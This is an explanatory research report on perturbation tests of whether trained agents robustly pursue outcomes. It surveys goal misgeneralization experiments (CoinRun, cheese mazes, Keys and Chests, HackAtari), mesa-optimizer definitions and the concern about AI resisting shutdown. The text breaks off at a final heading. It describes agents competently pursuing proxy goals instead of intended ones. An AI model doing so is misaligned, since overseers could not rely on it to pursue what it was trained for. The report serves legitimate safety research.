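# Perturbation tests of whether trained agents robustly pursue outcomes

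## What a perturbation test measures

In a perturbation test, an experimenter changes something about a trained artificial agent's situation, such as where its goal is or which routes are open, and measures whether the agent still brings about the same outcome. Success under familiar conditions does not show whether the agent is steering towards the goal or only repeating responses that happened to lead there during training.

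Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) illustrates the difference with two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One reads the rules and uses minimax, an algorithm that searches possible continuations for the best move, assuming the opponent also plays optimally. The other looks up each position in a large table of stored moves. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The minimax program then still plays optimally, while the lookup program loses to almost anybody. On Shah's account, people who ascribe a goal to an agent are predicting what it will do in new circumstances. The worry that a capable AI system would resist shutdown is one such prediction, which is why AI safety researchers care about ways of checking these predictions.

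### Agents, environments and policies

The vocabulary of these tests comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. An environment consists of states, actions, a transition rule and a reward. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the simplest kinds, a square grid. The state is the cell the agent occupies, and the actions are up, down, left and right. The transition rule moves the agent to the neighbouring cell if that cell is open and leaves it in place if it walks into a wall. The reward is a number attached to each state, for instance 1 for the goal cell and 0 for the rest. Researchers call this kind of environment a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present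 state and the action.

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent turns what it observes into actions. Arghal and colleagues' grid agent has a policy π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use a wider definition, under which the choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. Only the wider one covers an agent that counts its steps and ignores its surroundings. Running a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory h, the sequence of states the agent passes through (often written with its actions as well). The return of the trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it:

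$$r_\gamma(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_{t+1})$$

The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Training adjusts the policy until it earns a high return in the training environments, but guarantees little about its behavior elsewhere. A distribution shift is a difference between training and test conditions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The rules "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in those mazes, but they lead the agent to different places when the doors are blue and the red objects are not doors. A perturbation is a distribution shift introduced deliberately to distinguish between explanations that fit the agent's training behavior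 equally well. Experiments of this kind have found agents competently pursuing the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

### Two meanings of "optimizer"

An agent that steers towards an outcome is often called an optimizer, but the word has two meanings in this literature.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, called its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by starting from a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce an error. If someone overwrites the guess mid-run, the program still reaches the same answer, whereas most computer code would crash or print a wrong number after such a change. Billiard balls in motion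 do not qualify, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite does not qualify either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

Robustness of this sort comes in degrees. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, so it counts as a weak optimizing system, but a barrier halfway down will stop it. If a capable robot is added to get the ball to the bottom, it will lift the ball over the barrier. But the robot also adds weaknesses, since one flipped bit in its memory can disable it, while hardly any change that small will stop a rolling ball. A claim that a system is robust therefore means little unless it specifies which disturbances the system can withstand.

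Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Whether a system meets this definition depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its input-output behaviour. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned Flint's as one alternative.

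Both definitions exclude a bottle cap. Hubinger and colleagues exclude it because it keeps water in the bottle without running a search; its designer did the searching. Flint excludes it because a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. The definitions differ on trees. A tree is an optimizing system in Flint's sense because it grows towards full size after losing branches, even after someone cuts it at the base. Hubinger and colleagues put plants among the organisms that only carry out heuristics selected by evolution, where a heuristic is a response that selects an action without comparing possible futures.

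A perturbation test provides direct evidence about the first meaning, which this report calls outcome-level optimization. A system has this property if it reliably brings about the same result from many starting points and despite disturbances, whatever the mechanism. The test can provide only indirect evidence about the second meaning, internal search. Hubinger and colleagues expected the two to be connected, because a system that computes its actions from an objective should keep pursuing that objective under distribution shift. But they also acknowledged that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent objectives.

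### Romeo and the iron filings

William James described an obstacle test in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), comparing iron filings near a magnet with Romeo near Juliet. Both move straight towards their object if nothing is in the way. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it forever without passing round its edge. If a wall separates the lovers, Romeo soon climbs it or finds another way. The filings have a fixed path, so whether they arrive depends on accident, while Romeo has a fixed end and can vary his path indefinitely. James makes the same comparison between air bubbles and a living frog under an upturned jar of water. The bubbles stay lodged beneath the glass, but the frog explores until it finds its way down and round the rim.

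James took the choice of means to a fixed end as the mark of a mind, but his own examples cast doubt on that inference. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, many frogs pause and use the left one. The frog passes James's test, but the mechanism behind its behavior is disputed. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere machine would only have waved the stump about. Yet the frog has no brain, and James himself compares the regularity of its defensive movements to that of a jumping-jack. He also concedes that an outside observer might be unable to tell automatic acts from willed ones, because both suit their ends equally well.

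Psychologists who work with perceptual control theory, which treats behaviour as a means of holding perceived quantities steady, later turned the idea into a procedure. *To Mix or Not To Mix?*, an article on evaluating psychological therapies, calls it the Test for the Controlled Variable. The researcher guesses which variable a person is controlling, disturbs it, and watches whether the person's actions cancel the disturbance. If they do not, the researcher tries another guess. According to *Living Control Systems*, a paper on honeybee behaviour, disturbance is the only way to identify such a variable. The same paper treats the knee jerk as control, because the hammer stretches the thigh muscle and the kick is the muscle resisting the stretch. On this reading, the reflex, like the frog, corrects successfully without anything like deliberation.

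### The parts of a test

A perturbation test of an artificial agent needs a hypothesised outcome, an intervention, a null baseline, a reference for the best achievable result, and a score that places the agent between the baseline and the reference.

The outcome has to be specific enough that the agent could fail to reach it. Hubinger and colleagues call the goal that a system's behaviour appears to optimize its behavioural objective. They point out that if anything may count as a goal, even a bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object more generally that behavioural measures depend on how the tester formalises goals and agents. For example, the same tennis match can satisfy two different goals, winning and winning within a certain time.

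The appropriate measure also depends on whether the agent is supposed to maintain a condition or achieve one. Leaf, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *Resilience for Goal-Based Agents*, describe a vehicle that meets a boulder on the road while driving home through mountains. It drops its empty containers to climb a slope and lets air out of its tyres to escape from sand. The vehicle gets home, but it would score poorly on a measure of how far it recovered its earlier condition. They therefore measure the probability that the agent reaches its goal within a time limit.

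A good intervention changes the factor the hypothesis concerns and as little else as possible. Arghal and colleagues reflect, rotate and transpose their grids, or swap the start and the goal. Each change preserves the grid's size, the density of obstacles and the length of the shortest path, so a drop in performance would not come from a longer path or more obstacles.

The null baseline is the score of an agent that ignores the supposed goal. Experimenters often use random actions, but Marklund and colleagues warn that the meaning of this baseline varies between environments. Random actions in Minecraft barely change the world and are close to doing nothing, but they could wreck a more fragile environment. An agent can also ignore its surroundings without acting randomly. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) describes a comparison by Raffin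 and colleagues between learned walking policies and simple oscillators that move the legs rhythmically without reading any sensor. The oscillators were competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the experimenters added sensor noise, the learned policies degraded sharply, but the oscillators kept working because they used no sensor input. Surviving a disturbance is therefore weak evidence of steering if an agent that cannot steer also survives it.

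For the upper reference, Arghal and colleagues compute optimal routes with A*, a standard search algorithm for shortest paths. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, choose a more forgiving one, the best result that an agent with the same capabilities could achieve:

$$\text{score} = \frac{V_{\text{agent}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

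The V terms are the expected returns of the policy under test, a policy that acts at random, and the best possible policy with the same relevant capabilities. An agent scores 1 if it makes full use of its capabilities, 0 if it does as well as a random policy, and below 0 if it does worse. A score above 1 means that the tester misjudged the agent's capabilities.

Suppose an agent reaches a moved goal in 60 of 100 runs, a random agent in 10, and the best agent of equal ability in 90. The score is (60 − 10)/(90 − 10), or about 0.63. The same agent would score (60 − 10)/(100 − 10), or about 0.56, if it were compared with a maze-solver that always reaches the goal.

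### Missing ability and missing goal

The test allows for capability because an agent can pursue an outcome and still fail to reach it. Everitt and colleagues ask language models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. A model that measures badly will build a poor tower even when it does its best. So the researchers test height estimation separately and simulate how tall a tower the model would build if it used that skill fully. Only a shortfall from that simulated height counts against the model's goal-directedness. This correction requires a complete list of sub-skills. If combining them is a further skill, a model that lacks it will get a lower goal-directedness score than it should.

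In navigation tests, too, it can be hard to tell whether an agent is lost or not pursuing the goal. Arghal and colleagues let their agent see the whole grid partly for this reason, because language-model agents with a partial view, including frontier models, did poorly and backtracked needlessly. Similarly, an agent that misses a moved goal may be heading for the old location or may be lost in unfamiliar corridors. Examining its trajectory helps distinguish the two, as does a control run of equal difficulty in which the goal stays put. Cherep and colleagues draw the general lesson from research on animal intelligence, where researchers have often failed to detect a capacity because of how they tested for it.

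### Five controllers for one maze

A toy case makes the later comparisons concrete. Take a maze of five by five cells with thin walls between some of them. The agent starts in the lower left corner, and during training the goal, a green square, sits in the upper right. The shortest route takes eight steps, alternately right and up. A longer one of ten steps follows the left and upper edges, except where a wall across the left edge forces it one cell inwards and back. A step into a wall leaves the agent where it is. Five controllers all solve this maze with the same eight moves:

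- (A) The memorised sequence outputs "right, up" four times over, whatever the agent observes.
- (B) The direction table stores one move for every cell, each leading towards the upper right corner, where the goal used to be. It reads the agent's position and nothing else.
- (C) The compass reads the agent's position and that of the green square, and heads straight for the square. It steps along whichever axis has more distance left to cover, sideways if the two are equal, and takes no account of walls.
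- (D) The amortized policy is a neural network trained on many mazes, with walls and goals in many places. It takes in the whole maze and gives a move in one step, because training has stored the mapping from mazes to good moves. It compares no routes when it acts.
- (E) The planner reads the whole maze at every step, generates routes from the agent's cell to the green square, compares their lengths and makes the first move of the shortest. Then it discards the plan and searches again from the next cell. It is the only one of the five that is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

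## Moving the goal

The most common perturbation moves the goal. During training, the goal coincides with another feature, such as a place, a direction or a colour, so following either one earns the same reward. At test time, the experimenter separates the two and records which one the agent follows.

Suppose the experimenter moves the green square in the five-by-five maze from the upper right corner to another cell and leaves the walls unchanged. The memorised sequence (A) and the direction table (B) still lead to the corner. The compass (C) moves toward the square and reaches it unless a wall blocks the way. The amortized policy (D) and the planner (E) reach the square.

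A and B will also sometimes reach the square by accident. Their route crosses seven cells on the way to the corner, and the square can go in any of 23 cells (25 minus the start and the old goal). If the experimenter picks the cell at random, A and B will step on the square about 30% of the time (7/23). This is the null baseline for this maze, so a controller that scores 30% has shown no sign of responding to the square.

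### Past the coin

Most later work builds on the experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The experiments used Procgen, a suite of simple video games that generates new levels automatically, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, during training, but was moved to a random reachable place in the test levels.

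The trained agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles in the test levels, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization, because the agent still acts capably but earns little reward. (They formally define "capably" using a score that compares agents with devices, which a later section explains.) They distinguish goal misgeneralization from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The reward function was correctly specified, since it rewarded only collecting coins.

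Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for an agent to competently pursue a proxy instead of the real goal. The training levels must be varied enough to teach robust skills, because otherwise agents tend to memorise action sequences that fail when anything changes. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the reward in training but not in the test. These conditions are weak and do not guarantee that the agent will learn the proxy. The researchers expect it to do so when the proxy is easier to detect than the real goal or appears more often.

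Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test environment. One of their examples shows why competent pursuit of the wrong goal can be worse than incompetence. Another team had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, often alongside a partner that knew the order. Shah and colleagues paired the agent with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner and did far worse than a random policy, collecting repeated penalties even though it could observe its past rewards. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which would usually bring no penalty.

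### Corners and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test in a maze, where a mouse learned to reach a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

In Keys and Chests, the proxy is a means to the goal. The agent collects keys in a maze and uses up one key for each chest it opens, and only opening chests earns reward. The training levels contained twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, while the test levels contained twice as many keys as chests. The agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only display its inventory.

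### Colour, shape and luck

In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, then tested it in mazes where it could choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The sampling error is about six percentage points either way, so this agent clearly favoured the gem. It is less clear that it did so because it had learned to seek yellow things.

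*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found that objects can disappear when the game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the red line disappeared about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time, so in many trials the agent could not have seen the line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze in which both shapes stayed visible, and trained over 1,000 agents in variants of it. The first agent again chose the yellow gem over the red line, and so did most of the next 100. But when the red line was replaced with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to how the agent receives colour, as separate grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn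 to find a yellow line through either channel. They suspect that agents relying on the red channel choose the yellow gem, while those relying on the green channel choose the green line. In a version with plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for a little over half of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the channel explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour.

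These agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. In a larger batch of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Another run of the same training may therefore produce an agent that generalises differently, so a moved-goal test of a single agent describes only that agent.

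Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested 108 maze agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. They had trained some agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, and the others to reach two objects in order. Nothing in this training determined which of two unfamiliar objects an agent should choose. Brown and Young nevertheless gave each object a single score for each agent and used the scores to predict choices between held-out pairs. The predictions picked the more frequently chosen object in 89.7% of cases, so the agents' behaviour under distribution shift was largely predictable.

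Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did, contrary to what the gem experiment suggested. Low resolution may have hidden the shapes from Langosco and colleagues' agent, but that cannot fully explain the difference. The shapes were visible in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze, and most agents there still chose the yellow gem over the red line. The safer conclusion is that neither feature is generally more influential.

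Brown and Young also found that agents kept some of their attraction to features of the first object after training on a second object that lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second object's new features. For such objects, reversing the order of training could substantially change the agent's final preferences. Brown and Young trained only one agent per training sequence, so their evidence for these effects comes from patterns across many sequences rather than repeated runs of each.

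### How often an indifferent agent gets the coin

An agent that runs through a CoinRun level will hit some coins by accident, just as controllers A and B sometimes step on the green square. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent with the coin at the right and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. Without a baseline, this might look like a moderately successful pursuit of coins. But a simple script that ignored the coin and kept moving right got it 55.50% of the time. With the script as the null baseline and a perfect score as the upper reference, the agent's score is

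$$\frac{59.13 - 55.50}{100 - 55.50} \approx 0.08$$

The trained agent covers about 8% of the distance between ignoring the coin and always getting it.

A small test would probably miss this difference. Suppose a tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The standard formula gives the number of levels needed for each of the two policies:

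$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 2{,}900$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 0.5913 and 0.5550, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen 5% significance level and 80% power. With 100 levels per policy, the standard error of the difference would be about seven percentage points, twice the difference. Chance would not plausibly explain the difference if each policy were tested on 50,000 levels.

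Even a real difference would not show that the agent was seeking coins. The script randomly chooses between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. It does nothing to avoid monsters or lava, and touching either ends the level. An agent that also ignores coins but survives longer will get further and run into more coins by chance. Armstrong and colleagues consider this a plausible source of the extra 3.63 points. They also observed the agent running past coins. In one level it jumped against the right wall forever with the coin in view behind it.

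A better null baseline would be an agent with the same skill as the trained one, lacking only information about the coin. Shah and colleagues obtained one by making the coin invisible to their CoinRun agent. The agent's average reward over 1,000 episodes was nearly identical with and without a visible coin, so it probably collected coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin, but their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than expected from this baseline, so it may have responded to the coin a little. The two teams used different training algorithms and networks, which could explain the difference.

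The same control matters when the agent has two objects to choose from. Ramanauskas and Şimşek put an invisible object in a maze with a yellow line and found that an agent heading for the line stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time. They therefore treat an 80% choice rate as a full preference, meaning that the agent may be completely indifferent to the other object.

The score of an agent that does seek coins could serve as a less demanding upper reference than a perfect score. Armstrong and colleagues developed a method called ACE, which lets an agent explore 50 test levels without reward and then constructs two guesses about what the training reward was for. A person picks the right guess, and the agent trains on it in the test environment. The resulting agent turned back for coins it had passed but still got only 71.70% of the coins. With this agent as the upper reference,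 the standard agent's result rises from 8% to 22%. ACE is proprietary, and the agent had extra training and human help, so its score shows what a coin-seeking agent can achieve rather than how ordinary training generalises.

### How much variety training needs

If an agent learns the wrong goal because two features always coincide, an obvious remedy is to separate them occasionally during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and more randomization reduced it further. The user adamShimi described the reduction as threefold in a comment on an earlier write-up of the experiments, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* by jbkjr and Langosco (2021). adamShimi also asked why the agent died or got stuck more often, and suggested that a few random coins might teach it that running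 right is not enough before it has learned to do anything better.

Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread over different ranges. An agent trained with the coin always at the far end did badly when they moved it. But when the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. It had never seen a coin in the left or middle of a level during training, so it must have learned something more general than a list of coin positions.

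The maze agent needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent got better at finding cheese across the whole maze, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised them, since the corner was by then an unreliable guide to where the cheese was.

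*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why a few informative levels may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the goal and the proxy call for different behavior in 2% of training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.02 in average return. If training stops once an agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may stop with this agent. The proof shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is.

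They then measured what share of levels had to be informative for ordinary training to work in three small grid games. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests. The agent stopped misgeneralizing once informative levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and key games, but 1% was enough in the dish game. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

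Goal pursuit can also be partial. In one of their analyses, they tested agents in a single maze with the cheese in 122 different positions. As the share of informative levels rose, agents succeeded across a larger part of the maze. A tester therefore needs to say how far and to which places the goal moved before calling an agent robust to a moved goal.

Their proposed remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best achievable return and what the agent actually gets:

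$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ, and the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary looks for levels with high regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is high in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary gives it more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent trained to minimise its worst-case regret would pursue the intended goal under any distribution shift within the set of levels the adversary can choose from, up to the accuracy of the training.

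Real training methods only approximate this. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the underlying levels were informative. The strongest method, which could edit levels and was given the best achievable return in each, worked in all three games at every nonzero percentage tested, down to 0.001%. When the same method had to estimate the best return from the agent's past play, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The regret-based methods also need a correct reward in the informative levels and an adversary that can find or create such levels.

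It can be hard to know which features to vary, because some stay fixed during training without anyone noticing. In one grid game, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting apples and let it pick up shields for protection against monsters. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around. When they ran it for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed instead of focusing on apples. Only the episode length had changed. Training on episodes of 100 steps solved the problem.

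### Other goals that fit

Moving the goal shows which of the separated features the agent follows. In CoinRun, it showed that the agent was not heading for the coin, but several other goals remained possible. In their early write-up, jbkjr and Langosco described the agent's goal as reaching the far right end of the level. The end wall is also on the right, so an agent heading for it would behave like one that keeps moving right.

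Langosco and colleagues separated these two possibilities by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. This rules out the wall as its goal and favours "move right".

The result also revealed a mismatch between the agent's actor, which is the policy that chooses actions, and its critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The critic gave its highest values to states near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. In the permeable-wall runs, its estimate typically peaked just before the agent passed through the wall. The critic helps to train the actor but does not directly choose its actions. If the agent had chosen its moves by comparing the critic's estimates for the states ahead, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The experiment therefore counts against this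 kind of search, but not against search with some other criterion.

The agent's goal in Keys and Chests is similarly ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues describe it as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The commenter adamShimi instead suggested "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". Deciding between these would require seeing what the agent does once it has every key.

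An agent that passes a coin may not represent it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent request help from a supervisor when it was uncertain. The agent rarely requested help at a misplaced coin and did so most often at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training. They also trained a second policy to decide when the agent should get help. This policy requested help only while a coin was present when it was given the game's images, but its requests did not track the coin when it was given only the agent's internal features. Trinh and colleagues conclude that those features probably do not encode the coin's presence. If so, it would be misleading to say that the agent prefers the end of the level to the coin.

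An agent that fails when an object is moved may have memorised a movement rather than learned the wrong goal. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tests robot policies that learned from demonstrations, not reward. When the experimenters moved an object, the robot's arm often reached for its old position, and success fell to zero once the displacement was large enough. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), the experimenters changed the object named in the instruction, for example from butter to tomato sauce, and the robot nearly always still fetched the original object. It might be competently pursuing the old target, or it might be replaying a movement that no longer has any target. Moving the goal cannot distinguish these two explanations. The same problem arises in the five-by-five maze, where the direction table and the memorised sequence both walk to the empty corner. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a related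 failure in language-model agents, which can learn to call a search tool because of an irrelevant cue in the prompt.

None of these experiments determines whether the agent searches internally. The planner would also walk to the empty corner if training had given it the corner as its goal, and the amortized policy reaches the right place without searching. Langosco and colleagues state that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization", Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned model that is itself an optimizer. Shah and colleagues likewise define goal misgeneralization without assuming any search or internal representation of a goal.

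## Blocking routes and disturbing the trajectory

An experimenter can also leave the goal in place and interfere with how the agent gets there. They can change the environment between the agent and the goal, for instance by closing a corridor, or disturb the agent itself by moving it somewhere unfamiliar or replacing some of its actions. An agent that steers towards the outcome should compensate in both cases, as far as its abilities allow.

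### Detours round a barrier

Psychologists test animals with a version of James's wall called a detour task. *Fixed β-VAE Encoding for Curious Exploration in Sparse Reward 3D Environments* (Lehuger and Crosby, 2021) describes it as a task in which the subject has to find the shortest way round an object to reach a reward. A common version uses a transparent cylinder, so the animal can see the food but must first move away from it. Researchers who compared many species on this version treated it as a test of self-control, because the animal has to suppress its urge to go straight for the food.

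The shape of the barrier determines which explanations an agent's success rules out. Suppose the barrier is a U with its open side facing the agent and the goal behind its closed end. Once inside, the agent can get out only by first moving away from the goal. A rule that only reduces the distance to the goal, like the compass in the five-by-five maze, will keep the agent inside forever. An agent that gets around the U is therefore using more than a rule of this kind.

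The pocket has to be deep enough, though, because an agent can stumble out of a shallow one. Take an agent that steps towards the goal with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2, and place it one step from the closed end. The chance that it gets N steps away before it bumps into the closed end again is

$$P(N) = \frac{3}{4^N - 1}$$

The chance of a lucky escape is 20% for a pocket two steps deep and 0.3% for one five steps deep. An experimenter can tell lucky escapes from real detours by varying the depth and running a jittery approach rule as the null baseline.

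Escaping even a deep U-shaped barrier does not show that the agent compared routes. An agent can also get out by following the wall until the way to the goal is clear, which requires no knowledge of what lies ahead. An amortized policy trained on many barriers would escape too.

Animal-AI is a simulated 3D arena built to give artificial agents tests like these. Its testbed contains 900 tasks, and *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes random and hand-coded agents for use as baselines. In a 2019 competition, developers entered agents without seeing the tests, according to *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024). Lehuger and Crosby report that the best entrant solved 12 of the 36 detour tasks and the ten leading entrants averaged 12%. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) found that AI agents did about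 as well as children aged 6 to 10 on basic navigation but significantly worse on detours.

Lehuger and Crosby later trained agents that could solve the detour tasks. They used X-shaped mazes, with the agent starting in one quadrant and the food in another. When the arms of the X are long, the agent has to move far away from the food before it can approach it. The agents first practised on 40 simple arenas and then on 18 X-mazes of increasing difficulty, and they received an extra reward for reaching states they had failed to predict. Training on the tasks without this graded practice did not work at all.

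The practice also changes what a successful detour shows. An agent that walks round a barrier without ever having met one must have worked out the detour, but an agent that has practised on 18 X-mazes may just have learned the manoeuvre. A detour test can show how the agent found its way only to the extent that the tester knows which barriers it met in training.

### Making the game easier

A new barrier makes the task harder, so an agent may fail because it relied on habit or because it can't do the harder task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) avoids this ambiguity by making tasks easier. If an agent plays a game well but does badly on a simpler version, greater difficulty cannot explain the failure.

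HackAtari (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) is a tool for altering the Atari 2600 games on which researchers commonly train agents. The games' source code is not public, so the tool overwrites a game's memory while it runs. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, changing the memory cells that control the cars' colours and movement can paint every car black or stop the traffic. By 2025 the tool offered more than 224 variations.

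The clearest case is Pong, a tennis-like game. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can find the ball by tracking the paddle. In the "lazy enemy" variation, the opponent's paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball behaves as before, but the paddle no longer shows where it is. Agents that had won almost every point in the normal game lost most points in this variation. Pictures of which parts of the screen influence the agent would not have shown this, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

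The table gives typical scores before and after several changes to the games, for agents trained with three standard algorithms, DQN, PPO and IMPALA. Blüml and colleagues trained some of the agents themselves or obtained them already trained, but all of them had been trained only on the original games.

| Change to the game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent's paddle pauses | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
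| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Space Invaders: shields shift by three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

To check that the variations were easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played its original version for 15 minutes and a variation for 15. Average scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. The label "simplification" is therefore doubtful for those two.

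Blüml and colleagues measure each change relative to random play:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

M is the agent's score and R is a random agent's score, each measured on the new or the old version. A change of −100% means the agent does no better than random on the new version. IMPALA held up best among the agents that learn from raw pixels, but it still lost more than half its margin over random play on 10 of the 15 games. Some variations raised scores. In the shooting game Star Gunner, DQN and IMPALA scored several times higher when the flying enemies didn't move.

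Blüml and colleagues conclude from these drops that the agents had learned shortcuts, choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. The conclusion is convincing for Pong, where the variation removes one specific shortcut. Delfosse and colleagues also trained a PPO agent on the lazy-enemy version from the start, and it scored 18, so PPO can learn to play that version.

The inference is weaker for other games. Turning the boxer red doesn't change how boxing works, but it reduced every agent in the table to roughly a draw, so a large drop in score may mean only that the picture is unfamiliar. Agents that receive the positions of objects instead of raw colours help to test this. One such agent's score fell only from 94 to 80 when the boxer changed colour, but from 33 to 0 when the cars in Freeway stopped, so colour cannot explain its failure in Freeway.

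Kangaroo shows a different problem. The player is supposed to guide a mother kangaroo up to her joey, but also earns points for punching monkeys. Without the monkeys, people reached the joey easily, and their average score in the 2024 experiment rose from 2,344 to 12,200. The PPO agent scored 0, but so did a PPO agent that Delfosse and colleagues trained on the monkey-free version from the start. This suggests that the original agent had never learned to reach the joey and had earned its points along the way, and its drop in score is not evidence that it lost that ability. In the previous section's terms, the variation shows which goal the agent was pursuing, not how robustly it pursued it.

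### Forced turns in Manhattan

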